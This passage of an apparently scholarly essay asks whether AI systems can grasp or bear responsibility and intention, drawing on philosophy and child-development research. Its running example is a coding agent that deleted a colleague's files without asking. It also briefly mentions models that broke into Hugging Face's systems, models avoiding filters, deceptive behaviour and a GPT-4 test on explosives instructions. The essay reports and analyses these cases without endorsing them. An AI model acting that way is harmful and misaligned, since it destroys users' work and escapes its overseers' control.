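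Training on feedback already meets some of these requirements, since it lets a model improve in response to its failures. Sambrotta argues that today's models still fall short, mainly because they can't appreciate punishment or reward. But this assumes that a learner must have something at stake, which his account of rules doesn't support. A pupil learning to add needs someone to mark her wrong answers, but she can learn just as well if she doesn't mind being marked wrong.

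His argument also implies that nobody could grasp the concept of responsibility without having some responsibilities. Yet people can understand a particular standing without having it. A lawyer in Paris might be able to explain English jury service in detail, although no English court can summon her. Sambrotta could answer that the lawyer learned what an obligation is by having obligations in France, whereas a language model has none anywhere.

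That is a fair reply, but it leaves open what the model fails to grasp. Suppose it can distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in new cases, work out who owes whom an apology, and correct a user who gets this wrong. Sambrotta would say that it has only a set of dispositions to make the right inferences. The remaining difference would be that nobody holds the model to its verdicts, which doesn't show that it has misunderstood anything about responsibility.

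Gubelmann's work suggests a similar separation. According to Gvoždiak's *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), Gubelmann also argues that the norms of a community's language leave traces in training data and that models can in principle learn them. A model could then learn the norms for promising without being able to make a promise. Leighton argues more generally in *Do LLMs Speak?* (2026) that debates about whether language models take part in conversation conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency.

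If a system can grasp the concept of responsibility without having the standing of a responsible agent, it can also give reasons without being responsible. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that "the model wants to avoid the filter" predicts the model's behaviour equally well whether or not the model is a subject with wants. The post raises the worry that people who use such language assume, without argument, that there is someone who could answer for the behaviour.

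If responsibility is a standing within a practice, it would be a mistake to look for a responsible agent inside the model. In people, the ability to give reasons has been a good sign of responsibility because the adults who taught children to explain themselves also held them to their explanations. A language model learns to explain through training, without a history of answering for what it says. A coding agent's fluent explanation may therefore be evidence that it grasps the concept of responsibility, but it is poor evidence that the agent is responsible.

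### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), apply the same approach to agency. They argue that people attribute agency to one another as part of holding one another accountable, and that it is not a property a system has more or less of. In some languages, such as Samoan, the grammar can show whether the speaker regards someone as the agent of what happened. An English speaker can avoid the issue by saying "the file got deleted."

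Drawing on work in linguistic anthropology, they divided agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others evaluate what one does, and that one has rights and duties to act in certain ways and to give reasons. They examined six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours.

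They suggest that people who use AI agents today ask whether they would praise or blame the agent, whether it is truly answerable for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect one back. If these questions sound absurd, they think it makes little sense to call the system an agent. They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by presenting its product as the one that acted. They would prefer regulators to license systems for limited purposes, as California has done with self-driving cars. California has also withdrawn such permission.

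The warning is useful but hard to reconcile with the theory. If agency depends on people attributing it, those who already treat the coding agent as an agent can't be wrong. Timaite and Castelle nearly accept this when they say that language models are agents for the researchers who study their deceptive behaviour. But a company can mislead people by calling its product an agent only if that description can be false. Timaite and Castelle also say that blaming a present-day agent seems pointless because such models don't learn continually. This is a fact about what the models can do, so the account depends on individual abilities too.

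### Whether blaming a machine has a point

Some philosophers think it can make sense to blame a machine even if it has no standing. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) distinguish whether blaming an AI system makes sense from whether the system is blameworthy. They consider systems that act on something like beliefs and goals, and ask which of its useful functions blame would still serve if people blamed such systems.

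They reject retribution, partly because blame probably can't harm such systems. Blame can change a system's behaviour if engineers build the system to recognise blame and learn from it. They even expect this to be easier than with people in some ways, because a machine won't be weak-willed or start blaming others. This seems optimistic, because a coding agent trained on users' complaints might learn to apologise more convincingly without learning to ask before it deletes a file.

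The remaining functions of blame depend less on how the system responds. By condemning slaveholders who died long ago, people work out what they value, protest on behalf of the victims and show one another their moral views. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. A pedestrian who blames the car makes clear that this is unacceptable, whether or not the car can understand her. Blame also helps people decide whom to rely on. After a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a football stadium in Munich and injured two spectators, a donor could reasonably have sent Greenpeace a critical email or given it less money for a while.

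The colleague who lost her results could blame the coding agent for all these purposes. Her complaint would make clear that her work matters, and the team might stop letting the agent delete files. Normally it is unfair to blame someone who isn't blameworthy, because blame hurts. Altehenger and Menges argue that this objection doesn't apply if the agent cannot be hurt.

Critics worry that blaming the machine will let the people behind it off too lightly. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes reason enough not to blame it, since they claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh. They add that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and that sometimes a victim needs support immediately, when the real culprit is absent. Agency washing makes the worry more serious, because companies would profit from it. But Timaite and Castelle cite experimental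 research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable, so blaming the machine may not easily distract them from the humans involved.

It is also unclear why people should direct blame at the machine if the blame has no effect on it. People sometimes curse a landslide, but nobody thinks this is a reason to blame landslides. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the car, unlike a landslide, has priorities to object to. But if those priorities came from the manufacturer, the pedestrian could protest against them just as well by blaming the manufacturer. Altehenger and Menges's case is more convincing for a system that has developed priorities nobody chose. Even then, blaming the system would reveal more about the people who blame it than about whether it can answer for what it did.

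### What children and companies show

Adults often blame young children, who are not yet fully responsible. Altehenger and Menges think this can be permissible because of its good effects, although the children don't fully deserve it. McGeer pointed out that blame also helps children become responsible.

On the standing view, children acquire their standing in stages. A four-year-old has to say sorry for breaking a window, but her parents pay for the glass, and it will be years before she can sign a contract. This suggests that people could give an AI system a limited standing before it had all of an adult's abilities, provided that someone else took on the responsibilities it could not meet. But adults give children this limited standing because nearly all of them go on to become fully responsible. To give it to a coding agent for the same reason, we would need evidence that holding the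 agent to account changes it.

Courts already hold companies to account, as in the Bank of New England case. The philosopher Christian List, whom Altehenger and Menges discuss, proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance would back each system, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. This looks like the kind of institution that Fenoglio does not rule out.

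Suppose the coding agent had such a fund, and the colleague received three months' pay from it to redo her work. Legally, the agent would have answered for the deletion. When a court fines a company, its managers notice the loss and try to avoid another one. But the agent would be just as likely to delete another file as before, unless engineers made its behavior depend on the fund's balance.

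## The view that a system needs aims and stakes of its own

Engineers could make the coding agent's behaviour depend on the balance of its fund, so that it checked files more carefully as the money ran down. Some philosophers would still deny that the agent had anything at stake, because the engineers chose to make the balance matter and could reverse that choice without taking away anything the agent cared about. On this view, conversation, training and legal recognition cannot make a system responsible if it has nothing of its own at stake. Supporters of the view disagree about what is missing, and their reasons don't all address the same question.

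### Borrowed meaning

A thought can be about something, such as a dog, and philosophers call this property intentionality. It is not the same as having an intention, since beliefs and fears are also about things.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality against language models. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people designed the scale and know how to read it, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken.

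Keshet argues that an agent is responsible only if it can commit itself to its actions. To do so, it must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own. He thinks an agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility requires. He concludes that language models are not responsible for anything because they have neither, although we can still call their outputs right or wrong.

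The title refers to how models produce text. A model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the program often draws from them partly at random. The same request might lead the coding agent to delete a file on one run and ask permission on another. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the draw is only the last step, and the probabilities could depend on something like a reason.

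He thinks they depend only on statistical patterns, because training teaches a model to predict existing text and never uses text the model itself has produced. That is true of the first stage of training, but later training on feedback uses the model's own answers. He would have to show that this later training also leaves a model unable to act for reasons.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects more generally to arguments that a system has no mind because it is "just" predicting the next word. We can describe almost any intelligent system at several levels. People detect temperature by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive neurons, but this doesn't show that people don't feel cold. Similarly, a complete account of how a model computes its probabilities would leave open whether it has beliefs or aims.

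Keshet also relies on Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. People outside would think he understood Chinese. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) calculate that a person doing the work of GPT-3, an early large language model, at ten seconds per calculation would need about 500 million years of 40-hour weeks to summarise one short essay. They doubt that our intuitions about the man in the room still hold at that scale. This weakens the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that such a large system understands anything.

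*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes better evidence against the comparison with a thermometer. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. From the network's internal activity, they could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The network did equally well in games that began with a move they had left out of its training.

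A thermometer's makers decide what its scale means, but nobody decided which activity in the network would stand for a black square. That activity came to have its meaning because tracking the board helped the network predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions that several leading theories set for representing the world, including having states that carry information about the world and affect what the system does.

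Keshet could accept all this and say that the states still mean nothing to the network. Searle could say what was missing because, as Shevlin notes, he thought genuine intentionality required consciousness. Keshet takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists in. He replies to functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, that the right organisation is not enough unless the system's states are meaningful to it. But functionalists dispute this, and he doesn't say what evidence would settle the matter.

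### Aims that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros offer a different account of what is missing, based on the enactive view that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Their basic example is a bacterium that adjusts its movements to reach more sugar. Its chemistry continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. If this stopped, the bacterium would fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks.

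They use cases like this to derive three conditions for being an agent. The system must produce and maintain itself, its norms must come from what keeps it going, and it must be the source of its own behaviour. A hospital patient in a nurse's care gets what she needs, but she is not acting.

Barandiaran and Almendros, who call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", conclude that it fails the first two conditions and meets the third only in part. People keep it running, it doesn't deteriorate if it answers badly, and engineers chose the measure of error that its training reduced. It acts only in response to a prompt, although tools and planning programs can give it more control over what happens next.

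They allow that people have norms at more than one level. A person's habits sustain one another and form an identity, which has norms of its own. In their example, one of them struggles to write a good paper because he thinks of himself as a philosopher. A hunger striker acts against what keeps his body going, but he may be doing so to preserve an identity of this kind, so he need not be a counterexample to their view.

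This answer makes it less clear that a machine must lack aims of its own. If a self-sustaining network of habits can ground aims, a system without a metabolism might have such a network. To qualify, a coding agent would need ways of working that it maintained by using them and would otherwise lose, and it would have to act to preserve them. Present agents don't seem to be like this, but the account doesn't rule out building one that is.

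Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's claims about present systems also don't fit training on rewards well. They say that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity. That is usually true during use, when its weights stay fixed. But they also describe the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason by writing out chains of steps. This training compared different chains and reinforced the better ones, so the model's earlier outputs affected its later behaviour. They also say that models never realise they have made a mistake unless prompted, yet they describe reasoning models that have learned to evaluate their own plans.

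Engineers still decided which chains were better, so this training doesn't meet the condition that norms come from the system itself. The reason for requiring this is less clear. A child whose parents taught her to be honest can be honest on her own account. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that honesty has become part of who she is. If so, the important question would be how a norm works in a system now, instead of who put it there.

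### Whether a penalty can matter to a machine

Another argument is that anyone who takes part in a system of responsibility must respond to its rewards and punishments. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make this argument in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, writing that the law requires "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". A civil servant, for example, wants to avoid prison because her life is short, and she wants promotion partly because her family depends on her pay.

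They trace this responsiveness partly to our capacity to suffer. But they say that bureaucracies mainly need the responsiveness from their staff, not the capacity to suffer. If so, engineers might be able to supply the responsiveness, for example by linking the coding agent's behaviour to its fund.

The coding agent's concern for the fund would be harder to guarantee than a civil servant's dislike of prison, which nobody can remove by editing a file. Whoever runs the agent could switch off its concern, and would be tempted to if that concern made the agent slow. Companies pose a similar problem, because owners can empty a company of its assets before a court fines it. The law deals with this by restricting what owners may do, and it could also restrict what operators do to their agents. The guarantee would then depend on operators obeying the restriction, whereas the civil servant's fear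 of prison needs no such rule.

*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work on AI, gives two reasons why an AI system can't be held to account: nobody can apply a meaningful sanction to it, and it can't understand, experience or internalise the consequences. One interviewee, a strategy adviser, thought it was probably inadequate to punish a machine that nobody could rehabilitate. But engineers can retrain a model more easily than a prison can reform a person. The better objection is that retraining may be repair rather than punishment, since it can work even if the system doesn't mind it.

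*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold some AI systems accountable anyway, because an agent may cause serious harm when nobody can identify its owner. This is a good reason to give such agents assets that a court could seize, but it doesn't show that an agent would deserve to lose them.

### A definition that asks what the agent would do otherwise

Functionalists think these arguments rely on the wrong criterion. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that a system has free will if it acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. On his view, we should accept that a system meets these conditions if assuming so explains its behaviour well. We apply much the same standard to people when we distinguish a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker.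 List quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that human beings consist of trillions of cells, each a mindless mechanism. If people have free will anyway, having mindless parts doesn't rule it out for a computer.

Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it without showing that it has any. That is a fair warning, and it makes a precise test more valuable. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, provide one for intention. They say that an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make the other action just as good for the agent. Writing *a* for the action, *a′* for the alternative and *o* for the outcome, the basic condition is:

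value of *a* ≤ value of *a′* when *o* is guaranteed

Suppose a household robot values a watered plant at 10, the effort of watering it at -1, and the wet floor that results at 0. Its alternative is to do nothing.

| What we guarantee | Value of watering | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 9 | 0 |
| The plant gets watered | 9 | 10 |
| The floor gets wet | 9 | 0 |

If the plant is sure to get its water anyway, the robot does better by staying put, so it intended to water the plant. If the floor is sure to get wet anyway, the robot still has just as much reason to water the plant, so the wet floor was a side effect.

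The definition has to be more complicated when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose the same watering also fills a bird bath, which the robot values at 5, so that watering is now worth 14. If only the watered plant were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, and if only the full bird bath were guaranteed, it would be worth 5. Both are less than 14, so neither outcome passes the test alone. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 15. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to pass together, as long as no smaller part of the set would pass. This excludes the wet floor, because the plant and the bird bath pass without it.

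They add a similar restriction on circumstances. A video service may choose what to show in order to keep people watching. If a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the service achieves this goal but does not intend that result on that occasion, since the viewer would have "watched" whatever it showed.

The coding agent said it deleted the file to free space. It intended to free space if it would have left the file alone had there been enough. If it would have deleted the file regardless, it had that reason but, in Davidson's terms, did not act for it. An agent that wanted space would still have deleted the file even if the colleague's results were certain to disappear anyway, so it didn't intend to destroy them.

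Usually nobody knows what values an AI system assigns to outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on observed behaviour. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions give the same result if the system always does what is best according to its own values, however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

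The behavioural version is also very broad, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it would seem to intend to warm the room. They think it is more appropriate to say that a system has intentions the better it fits the model of a rational agent. A thermostat has one response to one kind of change, so we have much less reason to say that it has an aim than we do for a system that finds a new way to reach an outcome whenever someone blocks the old one.

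### What trained agents turn out to be after

Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. An agent trained on the standard version, where the coin is always at the far right of the level, kept running right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran right. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

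The first agent's makers wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to reach the end of the level instead. This is evidence against the idea that a machine's aims are only those of its makers. It doesn't answer the enactive argument, though, because a system can apparently have an aim without having a stake in achieving it. Nothing good or bad happened to this agent when it reached the end of the level.

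The tests on GPT-4, now an old model, were less formal. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model intended its first answer to get him to seek help.

They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped if the user mentioned a banana, and carried on if the user mentioned an apple. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. Their definition also counts the steps an agent takes towards a goal as intended, because the agent would skip any step whose result was guaranteed. The same reasoning could apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face in July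 2026. They intended the break-in as a means if they would have left its systems alone had they already had what they were looking for.

One test gave a misleading result when GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused after the user added that he already knew how to make it. Guaranteeing that he would have this knowledge changed the model's behaviour, so by the simple test, it had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was until he named C-4. Alternatively, the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. To rule out such effects, researchers would have to guarantee the same outcome in many different ways and check whether the model's response stayed the same.

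Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of stability is the main thing still in doubt. They argue that beliefs, desires and intentions require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence for such dispositions. They divide a task into parts, often write down a plan before following it, test their code, and change the plan when it fails.

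Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the goal, a new session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and training on feedback may produce only shallow tendencies that change with the wording of a prompt. The first reason is the weakest, because an employee who repairs a program at her manager's request still intends to repair it. The third is more serious, because an aim that disappears when someone rephrases the request explains very little about the system's behavior.

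Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own aims, or a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind behaviour that looks inconsistent. The guarantee test could help decide between them. If the coding agent only wants to please the developer, it should stop working on the failing tests once she is guaranteed to be satisfied whether or not they pass. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but they are more confident that models represent the world than that models have intentions.

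### Consciousness, bodies, memory and loss

The arguments against machine responsibility often bring in several requirements together, although a system could meet some and not others.

If Searle was right about consciousness, an unconscious machine would grasp no concepts, because none of its states would mean anything to it. His is the only argument here that makes consciousness necessary for grasping the concept of intention. If he was wrong, consciousness matters mainly for responsibility, especially for whether anything could deserve to suffer for what it did. Shevlin calls concepts such as belief and desire shallow because they may apply to a system whatever mechanism it uses, and concepts such as pain deep because they depend on particular mechanisms. Ward and colleagues treat intention as shallow. Guilt is probably deep, so a machine could have aims and still be unable to feel guilty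 about them.

A body seems to matter less. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a human who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires. She could also break promises and answer for breaking them. A court would need her body to imprison her, but courts hold companies responsible without being able to imprison them.

Lasting memory matters more to responsibility than to understanding. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. He understands what an intention is, and he can carry one out if his notes are good enough. But if he wronged someone last week, he may learn from his notes what he did but be unable to say why. The coding agent would be in a similar position if the developer opened a new session the next morning and asked about the deletion. If each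 session is a separate agent, she might be asking a different agent from the one that made the deletion.

A person can understand responsibility without having anything to lose, just as they can understand debt without owing anything. Whether being responsible requires having something to lose depends on what responsibility involves. Suppose a dying man with no money and no family destroys a colleague's results out of spite. No penalty can deter him, but his colleague can still demand his reasons, and he can recognise that they were bad. If responsibility is answerability, as Smith argues, he is responsible even though he has nothing left to lose.

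The colleague needs the coding agent to take her loss into account. She will have to repeat three months of work and may miss a deadline, and an agent could learn to give that proper weight before it deletes anything. Someone might object that a machine, unlike the dying man, will never know what losing something is like. A loss of its own would help if it made the agent more likely to keep giving her loss proper weight when nobody was checking.

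## How far people learn these concepts from conversation

Psychologists can test Frith and McGeer's claims about human development. If conversation creates the concepts of intention and responsibility, infants and animals should lack them, and children who hear little talk about minds should acquire them late or not at all. If conversation only refines concepts people already have, some version of them should appear before children can talk.

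Infants can tell a deliberate act from an accident before they have language, but explaining an act by what someone believed seems to depend heavily on language. Nobody has yet shown where the feeling of responsibility comes from.

### Telling a deliberate act from an accident

Behne and colleagues found that nine-month-olds were more impatient when an adult offered them a toy and deliberately pulled it back than when she tried to hand it over and dropped it. The babies got no toy either way, so they must have been responding to something other than the outcome. Frith, who describes the experiment, says the ability to tell these cases apart seems to emerge between six and nine months.

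Call, Hare and colleagues ran a similar test on chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. Without any training, the chimpanzees did more to get a response from a person who was unwilling to feed them than from one who was unable to, and they also gave up and left the unwilling person sooner. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) adapted the method for dogs in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* and concluded that dogs can also tell whether a person's action is intentional.

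However, an adult who is teasing moves differently from one who is fumbling. A baby or a chimpanzee might have learned that teasing movements mean no food, without any idea of what the person is trying to do. It helps that researchers have also used quite different tests. In one, described in a study of Tonkean macaques also called *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, two- and three-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans learned that a marker on a box meant there was food inside. The experimenter then placed a marker on one box and accidentally dropped a marker on another. All three species chose the deliberately marked box more often. But another team that used a similar method with chimpanzees found no such preference.

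The same study describes an experiment in which infants of 14 to 18 months watched an adult do one thing and say "There!" and do another and say "Whoops!" They copied the deliberate actions more often than the apparently accidental ones. This is weaker evidence of an ability that comes before conversation, because the infants may have learned from their parents what "whoops" means.

Results like these changed some researchers' minds about what makes people different from other primates. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, accept that some other primates understand more about intentional action than psychologists had believed. They infer that understanding intentions can't fully explain human culture, and emphasise sharing intentions with others instead.

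It is less clear what infants understand about people's aims. They may just treat whichever object someone ends up with as the goal. Failed actions are a better test, because the person never reaches the object. Infants of 15 to 18 months can work out what the person was trying to do, but the evidence for younger infants is less consistent.

In *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) found that 12-month-olds didn't seem to expect a character to like someone who had tried to help it but failed. When infants had seen a helper get a circle up a hill, they looked longer if the circle later approached a character who had hindered it than if it approached the helper, as though this surprised them. When the helper had tried and failed, they looked about equally long in both cases. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral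 Judgments* reviews several other studies in which infants did respond to what someone meant to do, so the result may depend on how complicated the scene is.

Understanding what someone wants also differs from understanding what they intend. Suppose a girl wants a biscuit from a high shelf and is still looking for a chair when her brother knocks the biscuit into her hands. She gets what she wanted, but not by doing what she intended. Many tests of whether children know what someone "meant to do" don't separate the two, so a child could pass by checking whether the person got what they wanted.

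These studies make it very unlikely that the basic distinction between deliberate and accidental acts comes from conversation, because infants and several other species respond to it without being able to talk. But responding to the distinction is only part of grasping the concept of intention. A chimpanzee that walks away from an unwilling person can't correct someone who calls an accident deliberate, or say that a man meant to wash the towels but not to shrink the jumper.

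### Explaining an act by what someone believed

Someone explaining why Tom shrank the jumper has to know that he thought there were only towels in the machine. Children become able to give explanations like this between the ages of four and six. Frith reports that by then they can say a boy looked for his chocolate in the cupboard because he didn't know his mother had moved it. They begin to explain their own mistakes this way at around the same age.

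A simpler ability seems to appear much earlier. Frith describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds watched a ball roll behind a screen and sometimes leave again. When the screen went up, the infants usually looked longer if the ball was unexpectedly there. They were less surprised if a toy Smurf had missed the ball's departure and so "believed" it was still behind the screen. The infants seem to have taken the Smurf's belief into account, although they could not have explained it. Other laboratories have had difficulty repeating several similar infant experiments, so the early ability is less certain than the later one.

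*Language and theory of mind* (Milligan, Astington and Dack, 2007) combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven and found that children with better language did better on false-belief tasks. The relationship was moderate to large and remained after accounting for age. Early language also predicted later success on the tasks better than the reverse. These studies are correlational, so a third factor, such as general ability, could still explain part of the relationship.

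Conversation with parents seems to matter especially. Ruffman, Slade and Crowe (2002), in *The relation between children's and mothers' mental state language and theory-of-mind understanding*, asked 82 mothers to describe pictures to their children at three points over a year. Children whose mothers said more about what people think, want and feel did better on later tests of understanding minds, even after the researchers accounted for the children's earlier scores, their language and their mothers' education. Children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later, which makes it less likely that mothers were simply responding to perceptive children. But mothers and children also share genes, and an observational study can't rule out genetic influence.

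Training studies avoid this problem because the researchers decide what each child hears. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Lohmann and Tomasello gave groups of three-year-olds different kinds of training over three sessions. Some children saw deceptive objects, which look like one thing and turn out to be another, while an adult talked with them about how the objects looked and what they really were. Others practised sentences with one clause inside another, such as "she thinks that it's a flower", without any deceptive objects. Both groups improved on false-belief tasks, and children who received both kinds of training improved most. Children who saw the deceptive objects with hardly any talk did not improve.

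This is good evidence that talk can cause the improvement, at least in children who are nearly old enough to pass anyway. It also suggests that talk helps in more than one way. Conversation can draw children's attention to how the same thing looks different to different people, and grammar can let them state a false belief without asserting it. For example, "Tom thought there were only towels in the machine" can be true even though the jumper was in there too.

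Most deaf children have hearing parents, who often do not know a sign language when the child is born, so these children may hear or see little language in their early years. Deaf children with deaf parents usually see a sign language from birth. In *Language and theory of mind: A study of deaf children*, Schick, de Villiers and colleagues (2007) tested 176 deaf children aged about four to eight on theory of mind. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were delayed, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English, even on tasks that required very little language.

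So deafness itself doesn't cause the delay. The researchers could not assign children to families, and deaf and hearing parents may differ in other ways. But the children's vocabulary and their understanding of embedded clauses each helped predict their scores, which fits the training results.

Late language might only delay an understanding that would eventually develop without it. The history of sign language in Nicaragua made it possible to test this. Until the late 1970s, deaf people there had little contact with one another and no common sign language. When new schools brought deaf children together, the children created one, and younger children who joined later learned and enriched it. The first cohort therefore grew up with a simpler language than the second.

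In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas tested adults and adolescents from both cohorts. The adults in the first cohort used few signs for mental states and generally failed a false-belief task that required little language. The younger signers in the second cohort did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

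The study was small, and its cohorts were not randomly assigned, but it is evidence against the suggestion that children only need time. The first cohort had lived among other people for more than twenty years. They must often have seen people make mistakes, and others had presumably thanked them, scolded them and expected things of them. This experience apparently wasn't enough for them to pass the task until their language developed.

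This result supports the social view's claim that language helps build human understanding of minds. But it also suggests that taking part in social life isn't enough, which is awkward for the social view and supports the idea that the important ingredient is in the language itself. The older signers did learn the new signs from other people, however, and the study can't show whether they could have learned as much by watching recordings.

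Researchers who count only references to beliefs and desires can miss other talk that teaches children about minds. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reports Alan Rumsey's analysis of conversations among the Ku Waru people of Papua New Guinea. The Ku Waru often say that nobody can know another person's mind, and parents and young children refer to specific beliefs and desires much less often than comparable North American families do. But they talk much more about lying and deceit. A child can learn a good deal about false beliefs from warnings that people lie, even if she rarely hears anyone say what somebody thinks.

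The age at which children pass spoken false-belief tasks also varies between societies, from about four to seven. Simpler tests that measure children's spontaneous reactions show less variation. Barrett, Broesch and colleagues (2013), in *Early false-belief understanding in traditional non-Western societies*, used such tests in China, Ecuador and Fiji and found results similar to those from Western children. We would expect this difference between the two kinds of test if conversation mainly affects how children put beliefs into words and reason about them explicitly.

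### Learning when an intention excuses

A child can recognise an accident without knowing whether the person who caused it is to blame. In Europe and North America, four-year-olds tend to say that a boy who trips and knocks a girl over is naughtier than a boy who tries to hit her and misses. By about seven, they clearly say the opposite. Parents and teachers encourage this change by telling the girl that it was an accident and that the boy didn't see her, and by telling the boy to think about how she feels.

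Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) asked whether children's moral concepts change between the ages of four and eight, or whether children just get better at skills such as understanding beliefs and controlling their impulses. They found that children start to use intentions when judging how naughty someone is, and that this then constrains their judgements of how much punishment they deserve. Similarly, adults rely partly on outcomes when deciding on punishment, but not when deciding whether an act was wrong. If the change came only from a better understanding of minds, we might expect both judgements to change together.

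Preschool children may be more sensitive to intentions than the story about the boy suggests. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments* used puppet shows and found that three- and four-year-olds judged niceness and punishment by what the puppets meant to do. They relied on intentions less consistently when choosing which puppet they liked. Children may find it easier to keep an intention in mind when they watch two puppets than when they have to remember a story. Some of the apparent change between ages four and seven may therefore come from how the children were tested.

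Comparisons between cultures help to separate what children learn from what develops with age. According to the anthropologist Eve Danziger, whose work Frith describes, the Mopan Maya seldom defend themselves by saying "I didn't mean it," because they regard this as irrelevant. They also blame a speaker for saying something false even if he believed it, and they scold children for pretend play.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, ran a much larger comparison. They told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers, and two Western communities, Los Angeles and the rural settlement of Storozhnitsa. In the stories, a man struck someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it deliberately,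 and in others by accident. Further versions left out whether he meant to do it and gave him a motive for or against it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the man deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

Across all ten societies, an intention or motive to do the act multiplied the odds of a one-step more severe rating by about five. It multiplied them by 20 for theft and by seven for poisoning the well, but only by 1.5 for eating forbidden food, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

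We should be careful with that last result, because the study averaged about 32 participants per society and each heard only four of these stories. Researchers could easily miss a modest effect in a group that small.

Barrett and colleagues also gave people stories in which a man deliberately hit someone for different reasons. The responses from Yasawa show that people there did not ignore reasons in general.

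| Why the man hit someone | Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa | Yasawa |
|---|---|---|
| The other man was attacking him | Praiseworthy | Much less blame |
| He had to get past to fetch a bucket and put out a fire | Much less blame, and praiseworthy in Storozhnitsa | Less blame |
| He mistook a play fight for a real one and stepped in | Much less blame | No less blame |
| He had a history of mental illness | Much less blame | No less blame |
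| He thought that hitting weak people toughens them up | No less blame | No less blame |

Excusing self-defence requires considering why the man acted. The islanders apparently considered this, but did not accept that a mistake made him less blameworthy. Barrett gave Scientific American a similar explanation for the harsh judgements about the well. People accepted that the poisoning was accidental, but thought that anyone who could cause so much harm had a duty to be vigilant.

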